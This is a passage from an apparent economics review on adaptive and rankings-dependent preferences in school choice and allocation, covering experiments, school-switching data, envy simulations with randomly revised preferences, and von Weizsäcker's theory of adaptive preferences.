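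### Valuing the same object twice

School records don't show how much a family values the school it got. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, measured this directly for everyday objects, in an experiment with 200 students at the University of Virginia. Their hypothesis came partly from school officials, who had told them that parents just don't like getting something they ranked low. They wrote it as a formula:

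*u*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + ρ(rank of *x*)

Here *v*(*x*) is what the object *x* is worth to someone regardless of how she got it, and ρ is a bonus or penalty that depends only on where she ranked it on her submitted list. Standard models assume ρ is zero.

The students first valued 20 objects by choosing between keeping each one and exchanging it for various sums of money. Then, in groups of five, they ranked a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a set of pens, and each student received one of these. Finally, they again valued the object they had received, by the same method. The estimate of ρ is the second value minus the first.

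Half of the students went through a queue allocation in which a computer chose for them from their lists. On average, the value of the object rose by $2.87 if the student had ranked it first and fell by $0.69 if she had ranked it fifth. The downward trend across the ranks was statistically significant (p = 0.019).

The other half used the Boston mechanism. The first round uses only people's first choices. Each good goes to someone who ranked it first, with a lottery to break ties, and these assignments are final. The next round uses the second choices of everyone still waiting, and so on. Suppose the lottery puts Carla first, Anna second and Boris third. In a queue, Carla would take the attic, Anna the balcony and Boris the cellar. Under the Boston mechanism, Boris gets the balcony because he ranked it first, and Anna, who ranked it second, gets the cellar. She would have got the balcony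 if she had pretended it was her first choice.

In the Boston group, first-ranked objects gained only about $0.60 in value, with no clear trend across ranks (p = 0.618). When Kloosterman and Troyan controlled for factors such as the student's first valuation and attitude to risk, the value fell by $1.81 for each place further down the list, compared with $1.24 in the queue group. But the effect of rank was no longer significant in either group when they controlled for which object each student had received. Most students wanted the backpack, so it is hard to separate the pleasure of getting a first choice from the pleasure of getting a backpack. Kloosterman and Troyan call their evidence mixed.

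The change in preference could also have come before the ranking. Students wrote their lists after the first valuation, so a student who had come to like the mug more in the meantime would both rank it higher and value it more at the end. The second valuation was also more likely to count for payment, which may have raised all the second values a little. The difference of $3.56 between first-ranked and fifth-ranked objects is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

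If the effect is real, it is the opposite of coming to like what you got. A student who values a mug less because it was fifth on her list is disappointed with it. If she were adapting, she would come to value it more, and she would have to adapt most if it had been last on her list. In Anna's case, ρ would make the cellar seem worse than if a landlord had just given it to her.

Some adaptation may have gone unnoticed, though, because the objects students missed were valued only once. A student who thought slightly less of her mug but much less of the backpack might now rank the mug above the backpack, as one would expect from laboratory studies of devaluation.

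### A reason to aim low

Normally, nobody can gain by misreporting preferences in a queue allocation or under deferred acceptance. *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* (Meisner, 2022) shows that this is no longer true if people care about where they ranked a good on the list they submitted.

Suppose Anna values the attic at 10 and the balcony at 7. She has a 10% chance of getting the attic if she asks for it, and she can certainly have the balcony. If she puts the balcony first, she gives up a 10% chance of gaining 3, which is worth 0.3. But she is now sure to get the first choice on her list, whereas an honest list would have given her its second choice 90% of the time. So she should misreport if getting a second choice instead of a first costs her more than a third of a unit. In general, if her chance of getting her favourite is *p*, she should misreport when

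(1 − *p*)(ρ(1) − ρ(2)) > *p*(*v*₁ − *v*₂),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of her favourite and of the safe option.

Even a tiny dislike of rejection can make it better to submit a list that doesn't match one's real preferences. If Anna is sure that only the cellar will be left, she will get it whatever she writes, so she may as well put it first and get what she asked for. Meisner proves that for any order of acceptable options, there are beliefs about one's chances that make it the best list to submit, however strong one's real preferences and however small the effect of rank. Honesty is best for every possible ρ only if no other list gives a better chance of getting its first option, one of its first two, and so on. Roughly, the options people like best must also be the easiest to get.

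Meisner's *Online Appendix* cites a 2017 experiment by Li in which four prizes had the same values for everyone. Only 61.1% of participants with the lowest priority submitted the true order, and 17.8% submitted exactly the reverse, putting first the prize most likely to be left over. Confusion might also produce such lists. In Kloosterman and Troyan's queue group, students who did worse on a short reasoning test were somewhat less likely to rank their top two objects truthfully.

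Meisner's result creates a problem for Narita's claim that most of the reversals in New York reflect real changes in preference, because the claim assumes that families have nothing to lose by listing a school they like. A family that hates rejection might leave a popular school off its first list and ask for it only once it has a place elsewhere. Its list would then change without its preferences changing. However, a second refusal would presumably hurt too, and the move towards schools nearer home looks more like families changing their minds about the journey.

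### Students who change schools later

Oosterbeek, Rozsos and van der Klaauw (2025), in *School choice, school switching, and optimal assignment*, followed 42,782 students whom Amsterdam had assigned to secondary schools by deferred acceptance between 2015 and 2020. About 18% later switched schools.

| Where students later moved | Placed at first choice | Missed first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A school they had ranked above their placement | not possible | 3.1% |
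| A school they had ranked below it | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| A school in the system that they had not listed | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| A school outside the system | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Only 3.1% of students who missed their first choice later moved to a school they had ranked above the one they got. Others may have wanted to, but popular schools in Amsterdam often refuse transfers. About 17% moved to a school they had not originally preferred to their assigned one, as did about 17% of students who got their first choice.

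Oosterbeek and colleagues suspect that many of those who switched had misjudged their original school when they applied. They used the choices of similar students to estimate how likely each student was to rank each school first. Students whose first choice was unusual for someone like them were more likely to leave it, and the model correctly identified over 60% of the switchers among students who had got their first choice. But some may have had unusual tastes, and almost a third of all switches coincided with signs of poor results, such as having to repeat a year, which students could hardly have foreseen when they applied.

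In Chile, many students still wanted the university programme they had missed. In *Dynamic College Admissions*, Larroucau and Rios used admission cutoff scores to estimate that narrowly missing their first choice made students 65% more likely to reapply and 58% more likely to switch programmes. Some had enrolled in a programme they liked less as a fallback, intending to try again. Larroucau and Rios attribute close to half of all switching to students learning how well a programme suits them, and the rest to these fallback enrolments and to competition for places. Chilean students can reapply every year, which may help explain why so many did not give up.

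In *The pandemic exodus*, Elacqua, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) studied families in Peru who moved their children from private to public schools in 2020. The government assigned places by distance, without asking families for their preferences, and used a lottery where a school had too many applicants. Mathematics scores mattered more when families decided whether to accept a place, while distance and other parents' education mattered more when they decided whether to stay a year later. Each extra kilometre lowered the chance of accepting by 2 percentage points and of staying by almost 4.

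Elacqua and colleagues decline to conclude that a year at the school changed what these families cared about, although it appears to have done so. Only families who had accepted a place could decide whether to stay. If the families who cared most about mathematics had turned down weak schools at the start, scores would matter less among those who accepted, even if nobody had changed their mind.

### When the first list is a guess

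Families' preferences may not be settled when they apply to schools. Lee (2026) argues in *Preference Learning in School Choice Problems* that what economists call a family's preferences are expectations about schools it has never used, and that improving these expectations takes time and effort.

In Lee's model, a well-regarded school is worth *v* + θ to a family, where *v* is the same for every family and θ, between 0 and 1, is how well the school suits that family. An average school is worth 1. Suppose *v* is 0.6. A family that knows nothing about its fit expects the well-regarded school to be worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and ranks it first. If it gets a place, visits, and discovers that its θ is only 0.2, the school is worth 0.8 to it, and the family will want to swap. Its ranking has reversed because it learned how well the school suits it, not because the fit changed.

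The assignment mechanism affects how much families learn about schools before ranking them. Under deferred acceptance, ranking the well-regarded school first doesn't hurt a family's chances at its other choices, so many families do it. Each family is then less likely to get a place there and has less reason to investigate whether the school would suit them. More families then rank it first on reputation alone, which lowers the chances further. If Lee is right, families in some cities may change their minds more often after assignment just because they had less reason to look closely beforehand.

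People sometimes change their preferences after learning who likes them. In an experiment reported in *Everyone Likes to Be Liked* (Opitz and Schwaiger, 2023), people ranked possible partners for a cooperation game, learned their provisional match, and could then revise their rankings. They did so 9.67% of the time if they knew only who their partner was, and 27.67% of the time if they also knew how all the possible partners had ranked them. People moved those who had ranked them highly up their lists. They correctly expected these partners to cooperate more, so the rankings gave them useful information. They also behaved more generously towards people who liked them, which suggests that being liked mattered to them in itself.

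A revised list is good evidence of what someone would choose now, and that may be all a city needs to run its assignment again. To find out whether missing a school made families stop wanting it, researchers would have to collect a full second list from everyone, including those with no wish to move. They could then compare families who had the same first list and the same priorities but were sent to different schools by the lottery. This comparison would not rule out learning, because the families would have spent the spring finding out about different schools. Researchers could separate learning from adaptation, at least roughly, by offering some of the disappointed families a place at the school they missed, a version of Elster's test of the farm labourer. But families who had adapted might then look just like families who had only said they no longer wanted the school to save face.

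## Replacing a disappointed person's preferences at random

Unlike school records, a simulation can show how much envy there would have been if the same families had never changed their preferences, because the programmer decides whether people revise them and by what rule. One of the simplest rules is random revision, in which a person who fails to get what she wants replaces her preference list with one drawn at random. Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa (2006), in *Fairness State with Plastic Preferences*, simulated people who do this. They called such preferences "plastic" and reported that envy grew more slowly among people who had them.

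Random revision only partly fits Elster's idea of an adaptive preference. Disappointment triggers the change, but the new preferences are unrelated to what the person can have. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes, for example, might lose interest in the grapes or want them even more. This is unrealistic as psychology, but it is a useful benchmark for separating the effect of changing one's preferences from the effect of coming to like what one has.

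### The store and the queue

The pair built on a model with fixed preferences from earlier the same year. *How fair is an equitable distribution?* (Ramírez Barrios, Díaz Ochoa and Schneider, 2006) had used it to study how the supply of goods affects envy. In the model, a store stocks *K* kinds of goods, with *G*(*k*) items of kind *k*. There are *N* people, and person *i* has a preference list *P*ᵢ that ranks all the kinds, so *P*ᵢ(1) is the kind she wants most.

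People enter the store one at a time in random order, and each fills a basket with *M* items. A shopper takes as many items as she can of her favourite kind, moves on to her second kind if the first runs out, and continues until the basket is full. *B*ᵢ(*k*) is the number of items of kind *k* that end up in person *i*'s basket. Nobody makes, destroys or trades anything, so the contents of the baskets and the *R* items left in the store add up to the original stock:

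*N* × *M* + *R* = Σₖ *G*(*k*).

This is a queue allocation with baskets instead of single goods. The stock of each kind follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter *A*. When *A* is small, the store has a lot of a few kinds and little of the rest, and the supply becomes more even as *A* grows.

### How the model counts envy

After shopping, people look into one another's baskets and compare them kind by kind. Person *i* starts with her favourite kind. If person *j* has more of it, she envies *j*. If *j* has less, she is satisfied and stops looking. If they have the same amount, she goes on to her second kind, and so on down her list. Identical baskets cause no envy. In symbols,

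*E*ᵢ(*j*) = Σₖ Θ[*B*ⱼ(*P*ᵢ(*k*)) − *B*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ(*k*))] × Πₗ δ[*B*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ(*l*)), *B*ⱼ(*P*ᵢ(*l*))],

where *k* runs from 1 to *K* and *l* from 1 to *k* − 1. Θ(*x*) is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and δ(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *x* and *y* are equal and 0 otherwise. The Θ term is therefore 1 when *j* has more of the kind that *i* ranks in place *k*. The product Π is 1 only if the two baskets tie on every kind she ranks higher (for *k* = 1 there are no such kinds, and the product counts as 1). At most one term in the sum can be 1, so *E*ᵢ(*j*) is 1 if *i* envies *j* and 0 if she doesn't.

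Suppose Boris and Anna are the last two shoppers, each basket holds three items, and the store has one packet of tea and five jars of honey left. Boris likes tea best and honey next, so he takes the tea and two jars of honey. Anna wants coffee most, then tea, then honey, and gets the remaining three jars. Neither has coffee, but Boris has tea and Anna doesn't, so she envies him. He doesn't envy her.

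Ramírez Barrios and colleagues list mutual envy as a possible result of a comparison. It can't occur with a queue and fixed lists, because people envy only those who went before them.

Not everyone compares baskets with everyone else. The model picks pairs at random, and η(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *i* and *j* look into each other's baskets and 0 if they don't. The letter *f* stands for the number of comparisons, which both papers also treat as a measure of time. The total amount of envy is

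*E* = Σᵢ Σⱼ η(*i*, *j*) × *E*ᵢ(*j*),

and the number of envious people is

*N*ₑ = Σᵢ Θ[Σⱼ η(*i*, *j*) × *E*ᵢ(*j*)].

Someone who envies five others adds five to *E* but only one to *N*ₑ. Economists have counted envy since at least 1974, when Feldman and Kirman published a paper that Hobara (2021) discusses in *Trial to count the discounted envy*. Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024) use both measures in *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation*, calling them total envy and the number of envious agents, and add a third, the largest number of people any one person envies.

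Which allocation is better can depend on the measure. In an example from Madathil and colleagues, four people each get one of four houses. One allocation gives three people their first choice and leaves the fourth envying all of them. Another leaves three people each envying one other person. Total envy is three in both, but the first has one envious person and the second has three.

### Results with fixed preferences

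Ramírez Barrios and colleagues simulated 100 people and 100 kinds of goods. Larger stocks reduced the share of people who were envious, from about 15% when the store had around 100 items of each kind on average to about 7% when it had around 300. Envy rose roughly with the logarithm of the basket size, *M*. It also rose when the supply was more even across kinds, which the researchers found counterintuitive. One possible reason is that when a store stocks mostly one or two kinds, many people get the same basket and have nothing to envy.

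Total envy grew almost in proportion to the number of comparisons. The researchers fitted a curve with a linear and a quadratic term. The linear coefficient was between 0.07 and 0.1, and the quadratic coefficient was a few hundred-thousandths. At *f* = 100, the linear term contributes between 7 and 10, and the quadratic term contributes less than 0.5.

Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa repeated the exercise with fixed lists before introducing plastic ones. They fitted their curves with powers of *f* and got exponents of 0.9, 0.97 and 1.1 for three settings of *A*. They summarise this as *E* ∼ *f* and compare the spread of envy through the group to diffusion.

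But nothing in the model passes from one person to another. Once the baskets are full and the lists are fixed, Anna either prefers Boris's basket or she doesn't, and looking into it only reveals which. If 7% of comparisons reveal a case of envy, 100 comparisons will reveal about 7 and 200 about 14. The count grows linearly with the number of comparisons even though envy isn't spreading, and it should stop growing once everyone has looked into every basket.

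*N*ₑ behaves differently because it counts each envious person only once. It rises quickly at first, then levels off as fewer and fewer comparisons add someone who wasn't already counted.

### Results with random revision

In the plastic version, a person draws a new random preference list when she sees that someone else has the good she wanted and failed to get. Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa again used 100 people and 100 kinds of goods. Total envy now grew as *f* to a power below 1, with fitted exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two settings of *A* they tried. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many comparisons reveal about five times as much envy, and with 0.3, twice as much. The researchers compare random revision to a force that slows the movement of molecules in a thick liquid.

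They also tracked the number of envious people, but reported it as a correlation between the number at the start and the number after *f* comparisons. This correlation took a long time to settle with fixed lists, but only a few comparisons with random revision. It shows how soon the number stops depending on its starting value, but not whether it ends up high or low. They also say that nobody is envious at the start. That would make the starting number zero, and its product with any later number zero too, so the graph must use some other starting point. They describe the effect as positive, but add that the process selects people who "never reach a fairness state".

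The pair mention a second kind of plastic preference, in which people learn from earlier allocations, but they did not simulate it. They chose random revision to see how impulsive people would affect envy, and they call its randomness a strong restriction of their model. They also concede that, at worst, adjusting one's preferences may amount to resignation. Their measures couldn't detect this, because *E* falls by the same amount whether a person has found something she likes better or has just given up.

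### What the paper leaves unclear

The exponents are uncertain because Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa describe their results in terms of *E*, but the axes of their graphs show ⟨*E*²⟩, the average of its square. If *E* grows in proportion to *f*, its square should grow roughly as *f*², but the fitted exponent is about 1. If the axes are right, *E* grows only as the square root of *f* with fixed lists, which fits neither simple counting nor the earlier paper. They may have plotted a square because, in diffusion, the average squared distance a particle travels is proportional to time. Even if every exponent were halved, those for random revision would still be lower than those for fixed lists.

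The meaning of *f* varies too. Ramírez Barrios and colleagues define it as the average number of people each person looks at, but in a diagram of three people they use it for the number of comparisons in the whole group. One graph in the plastic paper runs to *f* = 10,000, but a group of 100 people contains only 4,950 pairs, and each person has only 99 others to look at. On either definition, some pairs must have compared baskets more than once, although η can record each pair only once. Both papers mention rescaling envy by the number of comparisons per person. Dividing by that number would cancel the linear growth, so the curves presumably show the total before rescaling.

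The most important gap is in the description of how people revise their preferences. The pair say in one passage that people can set a new list "only once before the new distribution", which suggests one redraw followed by another round of shopping. Later they say that people look for new preferences at every comparison, which they say is why the simulation took so much computing time. They also don't make clear whether people return their goods and shop again or keep the baskets they have. Random revision may not have the same effect in each of these models.

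### A hundred people and a hundred goods

A simpler case, which appears in neither 2006 paper, shows how much these details matter. The figures below were calculated for this report, not simulated. Each of 100 people gets one of 100 different goods by queue allocation. Each person's preference list is an independent random ordering of the goods. After the allocation, everyone who envies somebody draws a new random list once, and everyone keeps the good they have.

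When the person in place *t* reaches the front of the queue, 101 − *t* goods are left, and she takes the one she likes best. She envies a given earlier person if she likes that person's good better than all of the remaining ones. In other words, that good must come first among 102 − *t* goods. Because her list is random, the probability is

1/(102 − *t*).

The second person therefore envies the first with probability 1/100, and the last person envies any given other person with probability 1/2. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) also gives 1/100 for the second person and 1/2 for the last person's envy of the person just ahead.

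The person in place *t* has *t* − 1 people ahead of her, so on average she envies (*t* − 1)/(102 − *t*) of them. Adding this up over the whole queue gives about 324 cases of one person envying another.

Every good has an owner, so anyone who misses her first choice envies the person who has it. The person in place *t* misses her first choice if one of the *t* − 1 people ahead of her took it, which happens with probability (*t* − 1)/100. Adding these probabilities over all the places gives an expected 49.5 envious people.

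*Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) proves that when people in a large group with random preference lists choose in a queue, about half get their first choice, two thirds get one of their first two and three quarters get one of their first three. Only people near the end do badly, and the last person is equally likely to get her first choice, her hundredth or anything in between.

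Now each envious person draws a new random list. Her own good is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so the chance that it comes first and ends her envy is one in a hundred. On average, 49.5 goods rank above it, and she envies the owners of all of them. The expected number of envious pairs is now 49.5 × 49.5, or about 2,450, while the expected number of envious people falls only from 49.5 to 49.0. The average place of people's own goods on their lists drops from about fourth to between twenty-fifth and twenty-sixth.

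Small groups behave differently:

| People and goods | Envious pairs before | Envious pairs after | Envious people before | Envious people after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 324 | 2,450 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

If Anna, Boris and Carla had random preference lists, random replacement would reduce the expected number of envious pairs from 4/3 to 1. With five or more people, it would increase the expected number.

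### Why redrawing backfires in a large group

People in a queue choose by their original lists, so what they get tends to rank high on those lists even when it isn't their first choice. In the group of 100, an envious person in place *t* envies 100/(102 − *t*) others on average. That is about two others for someone in place 50 and about eight for someone in place 90. If her preferences are redrawn at random, what she got no longer tends to rank high, and she envies 49.5 others on average. Only the last person can expect to envy fewer people after a redraw, and her expected number falls only from 50 to 49.5.

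In a group of three, an envious person has much less to lose from a redraw. If the second person in the queue is envious, she envies one person, and after a redraw she would still envy one on average. If the last person is envious, she envies 1.5 people on average, and a redraw brings this down to 1. An envious person has her second choice at best, which is in the middle of a list of three but almost at the top of a list of 100.

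Random revision can also make people envy someone further back in the queue, which was impossible under their original preferences. After the redraw, this is true of about 809 of the 2,450 envious pairs. In each, the person further back took a good that the envious person had passed over. Two people can now also envy each other, in which case both would gain by swapping.

### What this implies for the published result

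If people redraw their lists once and keep their goods, the total should still grow in proportion to the number of comparisons made after the redraw, because the lists are fixed again. In the simple case, it should grow more than seven times as fast as before. With the original lists, about 6.5% of comparisons between random pairs reveal a case of envy, close to the 7% to 10% implied by the earlier paper's curve if *f* counts comparisons in the whole group. With the redrawn lists, about 50% do. One redraw without more shopping therefore can't explain an exponent below 1, at least with one good each.

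With full baskets, the effect of a redraw depends on how mixed they are. Suppose Boris has more than Anna of *b* kinds of goods and less of *a* kinds. After she redraws her list, the highest-ranked kind on which their baskets differ decides whether she envies him. Each of the *a* + *b* kinds is equally likely to be that one, so the probability that she envies him is *b*/(*a* + *b*). In the tea and honey example, he has more tea and she has more honey, so the probability is 1/2. If Anna has a few items of each of five kinds and Boris has a basket full of a sixth, it is only 1/6. Late shoppers who end up with a few items of many kinds might therefore envy early shoppers with uniform baskets less after a redraw. Ramirez Barrios and Diaz Ochoa don't give the basket size for their runs, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

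A lower exponent doesn't necessarily mean less envy. A total that grows as 100 × *f*^0.3 stays above one that grows as *f* until about the 720th comparison. The scales of the published graphs suggest there may be a similar pattern in the results, since the vertical axis for random revision reaches 10,000 within 100 comparisons, while the one for fixed lists reaches only 1,000 within 1,000 comparisons. Axes can extend well beyond the data, but the paper doesn't establish that people who redrew their lists were less envious than people who didn't.

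If people returned their goods and chose again, they would choose by their new lists. If everyone had drawn a new list, the expected figures would be the same as in the first round, with 324 envious pairs and 49.5 envious people. If only the envious redrew, envy should be somewhat lower than in the first round, because everyone who kept her list had got her first choice, and no two of those first choices are the same. Most of the improvement over 2,450 pairs would come from the new round of choosing, so a researcher could not credit all of it to the change in preferences.

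The third possibility, redrawing after every comparison in which the person is envious, does slow the growth. Suppose someone in the simple case has just drawn a random list and compares herself with one randomly chosen person after another. The probability of envy at the first comparison is 1/2. If she is envious, she redraws, and the probability at the next comparison is 1/2 again. If she isn't, she keeps her list, which probably ranks her own good fairly high, and the probability at the next comparison is only about 1/3. Overall, the probability is about 42% at the second comparison and 27% at the tenth. Over ten comparisons she can expect to be envious 3.4 times, compared with 5 times if she had kept her first list. Between the first and tenth comparisons, her total grows about as *f* to the power 0.83.

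Redrawing preferences at random is the most plausible source of the published exponents, and it requires no force acting on envy. People replace only the preference lists that make them envious, so the lists that survive tend to favour what their owners already have. A person stops redrawing permanently only when the good she already has happens to rank first on her list. This takes 100 redraws on average, because each new list is drawn independently of the last.

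## Revising preferences in the light of what was obtained

In learned revision, unlike random redrawing, people change their preference lists by a rule based on what they obtained or failed to obtain. This can end envy in a single step. The name is slightly misleading, because people need not learn anything new about the goods. For example, Anna can decide that she never liked the attic without going into it.

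### Four rules for changing one's mind

Anna originally ranked the attic first, the balcony second and the cellar third, but ended up in the cellar. Four rules would affect her as follows.

| Rule | Input | Update | Anna afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote the missed good | the first choice she missed | it moves to the bottom of her list | balcony, cellar, attic |
| Promote the held good | the good she received | it moves to the top of her list | cellar, attic, balcony |
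| Adjust the aspiration level | how good her latest result was | her standard moves towards that result | attic, balcony, cellar, with a lower standard |
| Adapt tastes to constraints | how attainable each good is | attainable goods gain value and unattainable ones lose it | the cellar gains on the other rooms and may overtake them |

Anna still envies Boris for his balcony after demoting the attic, but she envies nobody after promoting the cellar. Demotion also puts the balcony above the attic, while promotion leaves the attic above the balcony, so a researcher could tell the two rules apart by asking her to choose between these two rooms, neither of which she has. Asking only about the attic and the cellar might not help, because both rules can put the cellar ahead. Vinckier and colleagues' snack experiment left a similar question open.

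The third rule leaves the list alone. The economist Herbert Simon described people as satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. What they regard as good enough can depend on how things have gone lately. A simple way to model this is to make the new aspiration level *a*′ a weighted average of the old one, *a*, and the latest result, *r*:

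*a*′ = λ*a* + (1 − λ)*r*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old level. Suppose Anna considers 8 out of 10 good enough, the cellar is worth 4 to her, and λ is 0.75. After one term, her standard falls to 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. It then falls to 6.25, and after eight terms it is about 4.4. She still ranks the cellar last and envies both of the others. The rule also works upwards. If Carla was content with 6 and the attic is worth 10 to her, she will expect 7 after a term.

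Aspirations affect behaviour because satisfied people stop trying alternatives. *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) models two players who repeatedly play a game with two actions each and change their action only after a payoff below their aspiration. Someone in Anna's position might likewise stop applying for other rooms once her standard had fallen far enough. Under the exact formula, her standard approaches 4 but never reaches it, so she would have to ignore very small shortfalls. In records like New York's, she would look the same as someone who had come to prefer the cellar.

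Welsch (2004), in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints*, models the fourth rule, under which people upgrade what they can attain and downgrade what they can't. They respond to the constraint itself, so they can revise their preferences without first failing to get what they want. Anna might begin to want the attic less when she heard how many people wanted it, much as Kay and colleagues' participants adjusted to election results and tuition fees that were still in the future.

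### A hundred people who learn

The example of 100 people and 100 goods shows how much the choice of rule matters. The figures here are a new calculation, not results from a published study. As before, people choose in turn, each following an independent random preference list, and keep what they get.

| What each envious person does | Envious pairs | Envious people |
|---|---|---|
| keeps her original list | 324 | 49.5 |
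| moves her missed first choice to the bottom | 274 | 32.7 |
| moves the good she holds to the top | 0 | 0 |

Demoting a missed first choice ends each envious person's envy of exactly one other person, the owner of that good. There are 49.5 envious people on average, so the number of pairs falls by 49.5. The only people who stop being envious altogether are those who hold their second choice. To remain envious, the person in place *t* must have missed both of her top two goods, which happens with probability

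(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)/(100 × 99).

Adding this up over the whole queue gives 98/3, or about 32.7 people.

If people kept demoting whichever good was at the top of their lists, about 7.4 of them would still be envious after ten rounds, but they would account for about 130 envious pairs. Most of them would have been near the end of the queue and got something far down their lists. Everyone would stop being envious within 99 rounds.

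Moving the held good up one place would give the same totals as demoting the first choice, since each change removes one person from everyone's list of people to envy. But the person removed would be different, as someone holding her fifth choice would stop envying the owner of her fourth and still envy the owner of her first.

The zeros in the last row follow from the definition of envy, since someone who ranks her own good first cannot prefer another. People may not revise their preferences so drastically, given that winning a snack changed its rating little in the handgrip experiment. None of these rules reallocates any goods, so there are still 324 envious pairs in every case by the original lists.

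### Tastes that lean towards current consumption

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) models preferences as changing gradually with what a person has been consuming. This describes getting used to a good less crudely than moving it to the top of a list. He asks whether economists can still judge changes by people's preferences if the changes also affect those preferences, and compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

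He first defines ρ(*x*) as the final state that a person's preferences reach if she keeps consuming a basket of goods *x*. Preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets *x* and *y*, anyone who prefers *y* to *x* when used to *x* still prefers *y* once used to *y*. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there if her preferences are adaptive. The definition also allows her to prefer whichever of the two cities she lives in. It excludes wanting Paris while in Berlin and Berlin while in Paris, a pattern he calls "anti-adaptive" in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005).

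Von Weizsäcker notes that this concept is closely related to Elster's, but the two are not quite the same. Fixed preferences count as adaptive under von Weizsäcker's definition, because someone who always prefers Paris passes the test. The definition also doesn't depend on failure. If a fox who never eats grapes gradually loses his taste for them, it makes no difference in this model whether he jumped for them, was too lazy to jump or had never seen a vine.

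Someone who prefers basket A when used to A and basket B when used to B cannot say which is better without first choosing which preferences to use. Von Weizsäcker therefore asks whether an improving sequence leads from one to the other. This is a series of baskets in which she prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced. He assumes people would choose such a sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change along the way, provided they don't expect it to bring them back to where they started.

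Adaptive preferences alone don't guarantee this. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three baskets, which works equally well with rooms:

| Room Anna is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| attic | balcony, attic, cellar |
| balcony | cellar, balcony, attic |
| cellar | attic, cellar, balcony |

Anna would happily move from the attic to the balcony, then to the cellar, then back to the attic. After each move, she prefers her new room to the one she just left, so her preferences are adaptive. Each move is an improvement by her own preferences, even though the three moves together return her to the room she started in.

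### When improvements can't lead back to the start

Von Weizsäcker makes three further assumptions to rule out such circles. The first is continuity, meaning that a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in the baskets or in the person's tastes. The second is non-satiation, meaning that people always prefer more of everything, whatever they are used to. The third is regularity, which restricts how indifference curves, the curves connecting baskets that a person likes equally, can meet. With two goods, two curves that belong to different tastes and pass through the same basket must either coincide or meet only there.

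With more than two goods, he also needs a condition he calls a triangle inequality. If a person can get from *x* to *z* by improvements with one stop at *y*, she must also be able to get there by improvements with one stop at some mixture of *x* and *z*. The idea is that people who resist change should not need a detour to get from *x* to *z*.

His first theorem is that, under these assumptions, an improving sequence can never return to its starting point if preferences are adaptive. He proves it for a simplified "class room model", in which people are fully used to each basket after one period. In continuous time, he must also assume that people get steadily happier with an unchanging basket as they get used to it.

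The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Let *U*(*x*; *q*) be how happy a person with tastes *q* is with basket *x*, and suppose that she is happiest with any basket when she is used to it. Then, for a move from *x* to *y* that she wants,

*U*(*x*; ρ(*x*)) < *U*(*y*; ρ(*x*)) ≤ *U*(*y*; ρ(*y*)).

The first step holds because she wants to move, and the second because getting used to *y* can't make her less happy with it. Her happiness rises with every improvement, so she can't end up where she began. But this proof compares happiness under different tastes, which the general theory avoids. The rankings in the table of rooms can't satisfy the proof's assumption, because they form a circle and happiness can't keep rising all the way round it.

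The second theorem runs in the other direction. It assumes that improving sequences never circle back, and that under constant prices and income a person always ends up buying the same basket, whatever her initial tastes. It follows that her preferences are adaptive, and that there is a fixed function *V* such that she can get from *x* to *y* by improvements exactly when *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*). *V* works like an ordinary utility function, although it doesn't describe her tastes at any particular moment. The second assumption is strong. Von Weizsäcker accepts that early tastes may affect the final result, in which case a person can get stuck with a basket that is better only than similar ones.

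These theorems apply only to quantities that can change by small amounts. They don't cover a lottery for three indivisible rooms, so they can't rule out Anna's circle. Under the promotion rule, she would avoid the circle, but only because whatever room she had would go to the top of her list and no move would count as an improvement.

### Coffee and tea

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, which could be coffee and tea. Let *z* be the ratio of coffee to tea that a person buys, *p* the price of coffee relative to tea, and *w* a weighted average of past values of *z*. Her demand is

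*z* = *b* *w*^μ *p*^(−1/γ).

The constant *b* reflects how much she likes coffee, and γ > 1 reflects how reluctant she is to replace one drink with the other. The influence of past consumption on her tastes is μ, where 0 ≤ μ < 1, and her tastes are fixed when μ = 0. The average *w* moves towards her current ratio *z* at speed α, so d*w*/d*t* = α(*z* − *w*), which is the continuous counterpart of the aspiration rule.

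With *b* = 1, γ = 2 and μ = 1/2, if prices are equal and she is used to buying equal amounts of coffee and tea, she continues to do so. When coffee becomes four times as expensive as tea, she at first buys half as much coffee as tea. Drinking less coffee then weakens her taste for it, until she buys only a quarter as much coffee as tea. An economist who saw only these later purchases might conclude that she had never cared much for coffee.

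The same numbers make it possible to follow an improving sequence (this calculation is not in von Weizsäcker's paper). If she is used to *x*₁ cups of coffee and *x*₂ cups of tea a week, she prefers a new basket with *y*₁ and *y*₂ cups when

*x*₁/*y*₁ + *x*₂/*y*₂ < 2.

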